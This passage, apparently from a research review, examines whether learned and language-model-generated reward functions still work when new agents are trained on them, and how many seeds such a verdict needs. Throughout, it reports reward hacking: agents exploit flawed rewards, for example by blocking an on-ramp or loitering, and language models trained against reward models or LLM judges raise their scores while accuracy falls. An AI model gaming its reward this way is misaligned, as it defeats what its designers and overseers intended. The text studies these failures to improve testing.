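Similar failures had already appeared in Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the learned reward from their best run in each of nine games, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained jointly with the reward, and those in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye did much worse. Training curves from three games, with one seed each, show the learned reward rising while the game score collapses. The agents were therefore optimising the reward successfully, but the reward was higher for their later, worse play than for their earlier play.

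Joint training avoids this because the reward is corrected as the agent learns. When the agent starts to exploit a loophole, the labeller sees clips of the exploit and marks them as bad, and the next version of the reward closes the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards, and concluded that people should keep giving feedback during training. That is good advice for producing a well-behaved agent, but the finished reward has been corrected only for the loopholes that one agent happened to find.

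### Errors that an ensemble shares

Ensembles have worked less well with language models, where the reward usually comes from a "reward model", a network trained on people's comparisons of written responses to score new ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) and five for fine-tuning (the later training on comparisons). The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summarising posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

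The reward models agreed much less when used to select or train behaviour. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate responses was best. Their agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved a language model away from its starting behaviour.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones, and did best when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all five members made the same mistake, which means ρ in the calculation above was well above zero. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

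*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit. It trains a language model on school mathematics problems, using other language models' judgments of its answers as the reward. Combining several evaluators made the reward curve smoother. But with extended training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with a single evaluator. "Stay inside" was probably a favourable case for averaging, because the errors in its outer room were mostly random, and averaging removes random errors.

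### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, can also produce a reward that depends on the agent trained alongside it. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to a shortcut in newer methods. Older methods train an agent to completion every time the reward changes, which effectively tests each reward by retraining. Newer methods, including GAIL and AIRL, keep the same agent and train it only briefly after each change. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't check whether the final reward can train a new agent from scratch.

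Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on rewards from a standard method of this kind, in the environments the demonstrations came from. Ant agents ended with negative scores, and Hopper, Walker and Humanoid agents stopped improving well short of good performance.

Three changes to reward learning made retraining much more successful:

- They fitted the reward to everything the agent had done so far, where the usual practice is to use only its latest behaviour.
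- They averaged five reward networks, each of which learned from the behaviour of a different agent.
- They occasionally replaced an agent with a randomly initialised one, less and less often as training went on.

The last change deals with coverage directly, because each replacement puts a beginner's behaviour back into the data.

New Walker and Ant agents still learned slowly on the improved rewards, so Sapora and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find a potential-based shaping term for each robot. The search ran for 300 generations of 64 candidates and scored each candidate by how quickly a new agent accumulated the recovered reward. This took 19,200 training runs per robot, most of them cut short, which is feasible only in a fast simulator. Agents learned faster with the shaping term on all four robots, and on Hopper and Humanoid they matched or beat the expert. Shaping leaves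 the optimal policies unchanged, so the gain must have come from easier learning. If a test had stopped early, the unshaped rewards would have looked worse than they were, because the poor results were partly due to slow learning.

The choice of algorithm also matters. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends PPO for recovering the reward and SAC for training the new agent. PPO learns only from the current policy's behaviour, while SAC can reuse old experience. A reward that fails when the new agent is trained with PPO might therefore pass with SAC.

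A learned reward can also be usable when the agent trained alongside it performs badly, so judging the reward by that agent alone can mean rejecting it wrongly. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, inferred several rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, then trained new PPO agents on each frozen reward. With one reward, the new agents reached their destination in 59% of episodes. The agent originally trained alongside that reward did so in only 4%, compared with 9% for random moves.

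But whether these rewards are good depends on the measure. The successful agents took less direct routes than the real ships. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed routes from the same kind of reward with a planning algorithm instead of PPO, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. A simpler reward, a weighted sum of features, gave the most realistic routes with the planner but did poorly with PPO. Testing how well a reward predicts an expert's moves evidently can't replace retraining. Another reward was the best of the recovered rewards at predicting the ships' next moves, but agents trained on it reached the destination in 35% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three seeds.

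### How long to train the new agent

The weighted-sum reward also shows how much training length can matter. PPO agents trained on it reached their destination 38.5% of the time at their best checkpoint, but only 17.5% of the time after further training, as they learned to loiter in areas where the reward was high. Evaluating only the best checkpoint would hide this drop.

Training length also mattered in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did well at first, but the glucose agents later got worse. The paper's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction to a flawed reward. In the traffic task, for example, the original reward is the average speed of the vehicles, and the self-driving cars maximise it by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. PBRR trains an agent on the current reward,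 collects comparisons between that agent's behaviour and a reference policy's, updates the correction and repeats.

The researchers ran their retraining check because of McKinney and colleagues' findings. They trained the new agents with the same algorithm as before and used only three seeds, which is few for a claim of reliability. Longer training gave equal or better results in traffic and pandemic control, but because of the glucose result, the paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

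This is sensible for someone who wants to use the reward, but the agent's safety then depends partly on when training stops. In the glucose task, the repaired reward leads to good insulin dosing only if training ends before the agent has optimised it too far. The cause may again be coverage, because the comparisons include only behaviour that agents reach within the usual number of steps, and longer training can lead to behaviour that no labeller has judged.

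The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a policy that is exactly optimal for the repaired reward in every round. Agents trained for a limited time usually fall short of that optimum, so the proof doesn't rule out the glucose result.

Training length is therefore a condition to vary, like the algorithm or the seed. A tester can train new agents for several times as long as the original agent and record the candidate reward and the task metric throughout. If both are still rising at the end, the learner needs more time. If both level off at a poor score, the agent is stuck, and a different learner or reward shaping may help. If the candidate reward keeps rising while the metric falls, as in the three Atari games, the reward is wrong, and a more capable learner would probably reach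 the bad behaviour sooner.

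## How many seeds does a verdict on a generated reward need?

A reward that trains good agents on five seeds out of five could still fail 45% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a reward fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 independent runs without a failure. Tests of generated rewards usually use five or ten runs, which are often less independent than they look.

A language model can easily write dozens of candidate reward functions. Researchers then have to choose among them, often after a single noisy training run for each.

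### The generate, train, score and revise loop

The usual procedure is the loop that Ma and colleagues introduced with Eureka. A language model writes a batch of rewards, the system trains and scores an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. Eureka keeps the highest-scoring reward from all rounds, so with five rounds of 16 candidates, it picks one reward from 80.

Later systems change parts of this loop. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, the LEARN-Opt system has the language model write the metrics as well as the rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have the language model revise one reward up to three times, guided by an automatic diagnosis of its failures. In *GIFT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to stock trading. Their language model writes extra inputs for the agent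 along with the reward, and the system then freezes both and trains a new agent.

| System | Seeds | Algorithms | Environments | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | 5 per final reward | PPO | two robot benchmarks | GPT-4 |
| LEARN-Opt | 1 in the search, then 4 new ones, for each of 10 rewards per task | A2C | 5 robot and control tasks | 6, and one mixture |
| Wang and colleagues | mostly 10, each with its own reward | PPO | 9 gridworlds, 4 robot tasks | 3 (two of them on only two tasks) |
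| GIFT (Wu and colleagues) | a separate seed check | PPO, then A2C | 6 portfolios in 6 market periods | not varied in the main results |

All four vary the environment more than the learner. Only Wu and colleagues changed the algorithm, and their system beat plain A2C in 28 of 30 comparisons. Their description doesn't make clear whether they reused the rewards chosen with PPO or ran the search again with A2C. A new search would make this a much weaker test of the rewards. A2C is also the algorithm most like PPO, and in Hungry Thirsty the reward results for those two were more alike than for any other pair.

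### One search seed and four new ones

In the LEARN-Opt experiments, the researchers ran the whole search ten times for each task, using a single seed, 42, for all the training inside it. The ten searches still produced ten different rewards because the language model's output is random. The researchers then trained five new agents on each final reward, one with seed 42 and four with seeds the search had not used.

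The paper separates the goal of getting a good policy from that of getting a reusable reward. Someone who only wants a good policy can keep the agent trained on the search seed, however the reward performs elsewhere. A reward meant for reuse should be judged only on the unseen seeds.

The table gives averages over the ten rewards for four of the five tasks. The results are from the version of LEARN-Opt that selects rewards using a ready-made task metric.

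| Task | Measure | Original reward | Generated, search seed | Generated, unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 8.12 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid | speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.33 | 4.53 |
| Quadcopter | distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Cabinet | share of steps with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The average generated reward beat the original in three of these tasks on the search seed but in none on the unseen seeds, although it came very close on Ant. Testing on the search seed alone would have shown an improvement that disappears when the seed changes.

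The same experiments give some evidence that seed 42 was not simply an easy seed. The researchers also ran Eureka's search with seed 42, and Eureka's rewards did slightly worse on that seed than on the unseen ones for Ant (5.28 against 5.55) and the cabinet (0.01 against 0.07). The paper's explanation is that LEARN-Opt's rewards overfit the search seed.

The results also varied widely between searches. With both systems, and with nearly all the language models, the average generated reward did worse than the original on unseen seeds. The paper therefore recommends running the search many times and keeping the best result, which itself introduces a bias.

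### Does the reward vary more, or the training?

A bad score can come from a bad reward or from an unlucky training run. Wang and colleagues measured both. Most of their tasks are gridworld puzzles such as DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each of ten seeds, the language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments) wrote a new reward and PPO trained one agent on it. The table shows the average success rate (%) over the last 100 training episodes, with the standard deviation across seeds.

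| Task | Task reward only | One attempt | Up to three revisions | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |

A single attempt can make an easy task harder, as it did in DoorKey 5×5 and LavaGap. Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. In "reward flooding", small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward for DoorKey 8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second kind, the code contains mistakes about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt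 fully documented the environment. A third kind, bonuses too small to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to distinguish from a training failure.

Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five rewards and five training seeds. In DoorKey 8×8, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variance in success, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, it accounted for only 7%, while training seeds accounted for 30% and the remaining 63% came from combinations of reward and seed, or from noise. With 25 runs per task the intervals are wide (0% to 63% for the reward's share in Hopper), but the difference between the tasks matters for testing. A single Hopper run is weak evidence about any reward, and when rewards differ as much as they did in DoorKey, retraining with one of them on more seeds gives little information about the others.

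Even with ten seeds, a measured success rate can be far off. Wang and colleagues repeated their standard revision procedure on KeyCorridor in several side experiments, with three to five seeds each. The success rates were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%, compared with 86.7% in the main experiment. Weighted by number of seeds, the repeats average about 50%, so the main figure was probably high by chance.

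One side experiment removed a warning to the language model that learning has stalled, and success fell from 71% to 18%. But the warning can appear only after more than 1,000 episodes, and these trial runs lasted 500. Removing it therefore did not change the procedure, and the 53-point difference came from three new seeds and new rewards.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a reward fails with probability p each time someone trains an agent on it, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

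(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none failed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger n the limit is close to 3/n. Five clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 45%, because a reward that fails that often would still produce five clean runs one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the reward will probably fail 45% of the time.

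The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tester fixed the reward, the number of runs and the definition of failure beforehand.
- The runs played no part in choosing the reward.
- Each run is an independent draw from the range of conditions that the claim covers.
- The grading itself makes no mistakes.

Testers can meet the third assumption for seeds by drawing them with a random number generator, but they don't choose algorithms that way. A tester who tries PPO, A2C, DDQN, SAC and Q-learning has chosen five well-known methods, probably because they tend to work and software for them is easy to find. These five are not a random sample from any larger population, so five successes show that the reward worked with those five but don't put a 45% upper limit on the failure rate with other algorithms.

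The tester can sample learners at random by first writing down a range, such as a list of twenty algorithms and an interval for each hyperparameter. A program then draws a new combination from that range for every run. The bound applies to the range, weighted by how likely the program is to draw each combination. A hand-picked learner that differs greatly from the rest can still be worth adding because it may reveal a failure that random draws would rarely find, but the tester should report its results separately.

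The grading assumption can fail too. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without a memory on a small gridworld task, using the same 30 seeds for each. An agent counted as having learned the task if it reached at least 75% success in two consecutive evaluations of 32 episodes each. When Reveron-Fonseca re-evaluated the saved agents without further training, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. The measured success of an agent with a true success rate of 75% will vary by about 8 points between 32-episode evaluations by chance, so an agent near the threshold can easily pass or fail.

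### Comparing two rewards

Finding out which of two rewards is better takes a different calculation. If both rewards use the same seeds, the tester can subtract one score from the other for each seed. Let V be the variance of these differences and δ the true gap. To detect the gap 80% of the time with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ² ≈ 7.8 V / δ²

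seeds. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of seeds. In the memory experiment, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a 10-point gap in final success takes 11 seeds and a 5-point gap takes 43. The yes-or-no verdict would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learned the task. Evaluating each agent three times would cut the 93 to 46 but the 11 only to 9, because most of the variation in final success comes from real differences between the trained agents.

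Generated rewards can vary far more than that. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same detailed prompt as the revisions, revision raised success in DoorKey 8×8 by 15.4 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% interval −5.5 to 43.8). The width of that interval implies that the difference on each seed has a standard deviation of roughly 40 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true gain of 15 points takes more than 50 seeds.

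They made this comparison for three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest difference was for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision raised success from 84.2% to 99.9%. But the original and revised versions did equally well on six of the ten seeds, so only the other four could show a difference. The revised version did better on all four, and the probability that either version would do so by chance is 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

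A few seeds can also agree by accident. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments and tracked the width of the interval around the average score. The width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. Someone who stops adding seeds as soon as the results look consistent will stop too early in these cases.

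A single run is even less reliable. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) retracts a claim its earlier draft had based on one run, which scored 0 out of 14. Across five seeds, the same training update scored from 0.00 to 0.86.

### The best of sixteen looks better than it is

When a search picks the highest-scoring reward, part of that score is luck. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good rewards, and one training run for each gives a score equal to the true quality plus normally distributed noise. The probability that all 16 scores are less than x standard deviations of the noise above the true quality is Φ(x)¹⁶, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The highest of the 16 scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the true quality.

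If 16 candidate rewards all have a true score of 60 and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will show about 78. Retraining will bring it back to about 60, and any of the other 15 would have done just as well. This happens even if nobody makes a mistake. A larger search increases the excess over the true score, which is about 2.4 standard deviations for the winner among 80 equally good candidates.

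Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If a share h of the variance between single scores comes from real differences between rewards, and everything is roughly normally distributed, the winner will keep about h of its lead over the average when retrained. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, h would be 96% in DoorKey 8×8 and 7% in Hopper.

Selection helped a lot in DoorKey. When Wang and colleagues generated three rewards, gave each a short trial and trained fully on the best, success rose from 58.3% to 92.3%. If every reward either works or fails completely, and a short trial is enough to tell which, selection would succeed whenever at least one of the three works. The chance of that is 1 − 0.417³ = 92.7%, close to the observed 92.3%.

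Retraining the winning reward on new seeds removes the bias if the tester reports only the new scores. The five extra runs that Ma and colleagues made for each final reward serve this purpose, but taking the best of ten checkpoints from each run reintroduces a smaller bias of the same kind.

The bias also returns if someone uses the new scores to choose again. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten cabinet rewards, in the version with a ready-made metric, averaged 0.54 on the four unseen seeds, against 0.36 for the original reward. But it was chosen using those same four scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.36. Its average therefore has a standard error of 0.18, while the averages of the ten rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.22. If the other rewards were as variable as the winner, most of its lead was luck. Rewards that nearly always fail vary less, so luck probably mattered less than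 this suggests. Measuring how good the winner is would still require fresh seeds.

### Fifty trainings of ten rewards

Suppose a language model writes ten rewards and a tester trains five agents on each, using new seeds for every run. If none of the 50 runs fails, the formula for clean records puts the average failure rate across those ten rewards below 6%. That bound does not apply to the generator's failure rate, which is the rate that matters to someone who plans to ask the same language model for an eleventh reward.

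Five agents that train on the same reward tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from the choice of reward. With k rewards and m runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

σ² (ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)) = (σ²/km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The last factor shows how much information the repetition costs. Dividing the number of runs by it gives an equivalent number of independent runs. For 50 runs of ten rewards this is

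- about 10 if ρ = 0.96, as in DoorKey 8×8,
- about 17 if ρ = 0.5, as in KeyCorridor,
- about 39 if ρ = 0.07, as in Hopper.

In DoorKey the 50 runs thus give hardly more information than one run of each reward, and if none of them failed, the upper limit on the generator's failure rate would be about 25%. With a fixed number of training runs, a tester should use more rewards and fewer runs of each to judge the generator, but needs to use all the runs on a single reward to judge that reward.

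Wang and colleagues used a new reward for every seed, which suits a claim about the generator. However, their "10 seeds" never test the same reward twice, and they acknowledge that this mixes variation between rewards with variation between training runs. They also measured the two separately on DoorKey 8×8. Training one reward ten times gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while training ten rewards on one seed gave a standard deviation of 47.5 points. Retraining only that one reward would have made the results look very stable.

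Sharing seeds between rewards adds another dependence. LEARN-Opt used the same four unseen seeds for every reward. That makes the comparison between rewards fairer, but if those seeds happen to be easy, all the rewards score higher, and testing more rewards won't correct the bias.

Testing one trained agent many times has the same problem. LEARN-Opt tested each agent in 128 simulated copies of the environment, which measures that agent's performance precisely but adds no information about other seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about language models, where test prompts are repeated measurements of one trained policy and can't replace retraining with new seeds.

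Wu and colleagues report that GIFT beat plain PPO in 160 of 180 comparisons, which cover five measures for each of 36 combinations of portfolio and market period. These comparisons are not independent. For each combination, all five measures come from the same series of daily returns, and four of them measure risk alone or combine it with return. The 36 combinations are not independent either, because the portfolios went through the same six market periods.

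An evaluation needs a random sample of environments as well as seeds. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 21 seeds would estimate the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points on the 64 test maps. A claim about new maps would need 178 seeds, because more seeds don't make up for having only 64 maps. Adding maps would be much more efficient.

Fixing the language model's seed doesn't always reproduce the same reward. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) passes a seed with each request but notes that the provider's answers still vary. Testers therefore need to save the reward's code. Wang and colleagues published their reward code, so others can repeat the training without calling the language model again.

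### Mean, interquartile mean, worst case or pass rate

Two papers shaped how researchers now report repeated runs. According to Reveron-Fonseca, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning results can change with the seed and implementation details. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues argued that averages from a few runs can mislead. They recommended reporting intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes the standard as running 5 to 20 seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

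The choice of summary can hide the failures that a tester is looking for. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve the learning algorithm instead of the reward, but it publishes individual scores that make a useful example. On one task the original algorithm scored −200 on all ten seeds. The evolved one scored

−120.6, −120.7, −124.4, −124.8, −128.8, −134.7, −141.2, −153.9, −200.0 and −200.0.

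It was therefore a clear improvement on eight seeds and no improvement on two. The usual summaries describe this very differently:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | −144.9 |
| Interquartile mean (without the two lowest and two highest) | −134.6 |
| Worst case | −200.0 |
| Pass rate (better than −200) | 8 out of 10 |

The mean doesn't show that two runs failed, because ten runs that all scored about −145 would have the same mean. In DoorKey 8×8, the mean for a single attempt was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3, but probably almost none of the runs scored near that mean, because most rewards either worked or failed.

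The interquartile mean excludes the two failures. This makes it a stable measure of typical performance, which is useful for comparing algorithms over many tasks. But it is a poor measure of reliability, because up to a quarter of the runs can fail without affecting it. When no runs collapse, it differs little from the ordinary mean. For the agents with memory in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the mean was 84.0% and the interquartile mean was 84.9%.

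The worst case does show a failure, but it depends on the number of runs. Adding runs can lower it but never raise it, so a reward with 50 runs tends to look worse than an equally good one with five. With few runs, the worst case can also miss the problem. Three seeds drawn from the ten above would miss both failures 47% of the time. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting the worst case together with an average over the worst share of outcomes, which depends less on a single run.

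The pass rate measures what a test of a reward is meant to find out, and it gives a simple upper limit on the failure rate. For example, two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 51%. The weakness of the pass rate is that it depends on a threshold, and the verdicts are mostly noise if typical scores lie close to it, as in the memory experiment. When successes and failures score far apart, as in DoorKey, almost any threshold between them gives the same result.

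A pass can also hide a much lower return. Wu and colleagues count a win when GIFT is better on at least four of five measures. In one period, the energy portfolio returned 23.9% with GIFT and 40.3% with plain PPO, but this counted as a win because GIFT took less risk. Whether it should count as one depends on what the investor wanted.

A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that reached it, so a tester doesn't have to choose one threshold. With ten or twenty runs, the tester can print all the scores instead.

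## Do learned intrinsic rewards transfer to new agents and environments?

In one small gridworld, a reward learned with one kind of agent also worked for agents with different actions or a different learning algorithm. On a simulated robot arm, learned rewards worked as well as before when objects moved to new positions, but did much worse on new kinds of task. These tests are few and mostly easy. The theory behind such rewards gives no reason to expect them to transfer from one agent to another.

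An intrinsic reward helps an agent learn, such as a bonus for visiting new places, while the extrinsic reward defines the task. Researchers write most intrinsic rewards by hand, but a program can also search for or train one, keeping whatever leads agents to collect the most extrinsic reward. Total extrinsic reward is then the task metric.

### The optimal reward problem

Much of this work starts from a definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. It takes a particular agent A, a set R of rewards that the agent can use, a distribution P over environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history h of learning and acting. The optimal reward is

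r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)],

where h is the history that agent A produces when it learns from r in an environment drawn from P. In the notation used earlier for overfitting, r* is the reward with the highest J(r, D) when every context in D contains the same agent and only the environment varies. No other reward in the set beats it over those environments, but the definition says nothing about any other agent.

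Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward by brute force, testing 3,240 rewards with Q-learning agents in an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, where each agent lives one continuous life of 75,000 steps. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], in the order used before (hungry and thirsty; hungry, not thirsty; fed, thirsty; fed, not thirsty). Drinking adds nothing to fitness, yet every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when it wasn't thirsty. The size of this difference mattered, and 0.04 was best.

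The task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], did very poorly with these agents. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because it lacks the negative values that make untried actions look better than tried ones. But in later experiments by Booth and colleagues, where agents had a million steps to learn, it was the best reward for both PPO and A2C. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner, and probably on how long it has to learn.

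In a second gridworld, an agent has to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards for this version gives a hungry agent −0.01 when a box is half open and −0.05 in most other conditions. Agents trained on it spend the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and can eat as soon as food appears. The reward encourages behaviour that is useless at first because it helps this agent eat later.

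### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain why the best reward can differ from the designer's goal. Real agents have limited foresight, memory and learning ability, and a well-chosen reward can partly make up for these limits. They conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

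Their first experiment varies one limit, the agent's planning depth. A simulated bird looks for a worm in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but plans only d steps ahead, and the longest plan it needs is eight steps. If the worm is more than d steps away, every action looks equally good to the bird, so it moves at random.

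Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that square. The bonus makes a short-sighted bird search the corridors systematically. It made no difference at planning depth d = 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or from d = 8 upwards, where it can always plan its way to the worm. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

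The rewards were chosen separately for each planning depth, so the results don't show how a bird with one depth would do with a reward chosen for another. But a bird that can plan all the way to the worm doesn't need a bonus for searching, and a large bonus might distract it. This is why the theory doesn't guarantee transfer between agents.

A second experiment shows how far such a reward can be from what the designer wants. The bird can plan without limit, but it can't see the worm until it is standing on it and doesn't remember where it has looked. With the designer's own reward, 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps. Moving at random would have yielded about 700 worms in that time. The best reward in the search raised the rate to 75 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for an agent that keeps track of where the worm might be.

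That reward gives 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 per step for variety. Someone who saw only those numbers would think the designer wanted exploration and cared little about worms. A tester who used only this learner would have rejected the reward that specifies the task exactly.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, but that is little help to an agent that can't reach one. In his thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) points out that shaping rewards generally don't take the agent's properties into account, and that even the best of them fall short for some agents.

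### The same agent in a different world

Sorg and colleagues ran a small transfer test between two gridworlds that expose flaws in the agent's model of its surroundings. In the Dark Room, the agent can't tell two squares in the middle apart. With the designer's reward, it keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the Windy world, a fan in one square blows the agent away from the worm, but in the agent's model, movement doesn't depend on where the worm is. In both worlds, the agent would do better to take the longer route.

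The rewards found by search combine a reward for eating, a penalty for going where the agent's own model predicts badly, and a small bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Sorg and colleagues then swapped the two best rewards between the worlds and also tried a rounded version of both. The table gives worms per 1,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 13.8 | 33.5 |
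| Best reward found for the Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best reward found for Windy | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded version | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Reference agent that takes the long way round | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Swapping the rewards between the Dark Room and Windy barely reduced performance, but the two rewards were nearly identical to begin with. The weights on eating, model error and rare actions were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047 for the Dark Room, and 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048 for Windy. It is more informative that two separate searches found almost the same reward. They probably did so because the penalty depends on the agent's prediction errors rather than on particular squares.

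The agent was the same in both worlds. A reward of this kind might also suit a better agent, because an agent with an accurate model would make few errors and the penalty would nearly vanish. The variety bonus in the worm-hunting experiments would not fade in this way, because it continues for as long as the agent lives. Sorg and colleagues tested neither reward on a different agent.

The last experiment by Sorg and colleagues comes closer to varying the learner. In Acrobot, an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The Q-learning agent divides each joint's angle and speed into k intervals, and they searched for the best reward at each of several values of k. The best reward was always close to h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest, k = 2. So one reward can be best for several learners,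 at least when they differ in only one setting.

A stronger learner might expose a problem with this reward. The episode ends when the tip crosses the line at h = 0.5, so an agent that kept the tip just below the line would earn up to 0.4 per step without ever finishing. The arm may be too weak to hold the tip there, and the agents had only 50 episodes to learn to do it. Still, a reward that helps weak learners can have an undesirable optimum that only strong learners reach.

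### A reward trained over whole lifetimes

Exhaustive search works only for rewards with a few parameters. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaces it with a gradient method that works only for agents that plan by looking ahead. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural-network reward for agents that learn, then tests it on other kinds of agents.

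Their method divides training into lifetimes. At the start of each, the program draws a new task and a new agent with random parameters, and the agent then learns over many episodes. Only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next. The agent trains entirely on the intrinsic reward, and the reward network trains to maximise the lifetime return, which is the extrinsic reward summed (with discounting) over all the agent's episodes:

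J(η) = E[G_life], where G_life = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ₊₁.

Here η stands for the parameters of the reward network, and the average covers tasks and starting agents.

The reward network is recurrent, so it has a memory. At each step it receives the agent's states, actions and extrinsic rewards so far, and a marker for the end of each episode, and outputs a single number. It can therefore reward the same state differently depending on what happened earlier in the agent's life.

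To improve this network, the method estimates a meta-gradient:

∇_η J = E[G_life · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ].

The last factor measures how a small change in the reward would have altered the agent's parameters θ. The middle factor measures how a change in θ alters the probability of the action the agent took. The first factor is the extrinsic return that followed that action. Tracing these effects through thousands of learning updates is infeasible, so the method stops after five updates and uses a second network to estimate the return for the rest of the lifetime. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times.

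They trained a separate reward for each of four gridworld tasks.

| Task | Episodes per lifetime | What the agent has to deal with | What the learned reward encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | an invisible goal in one of four rooms | visiting new squares until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
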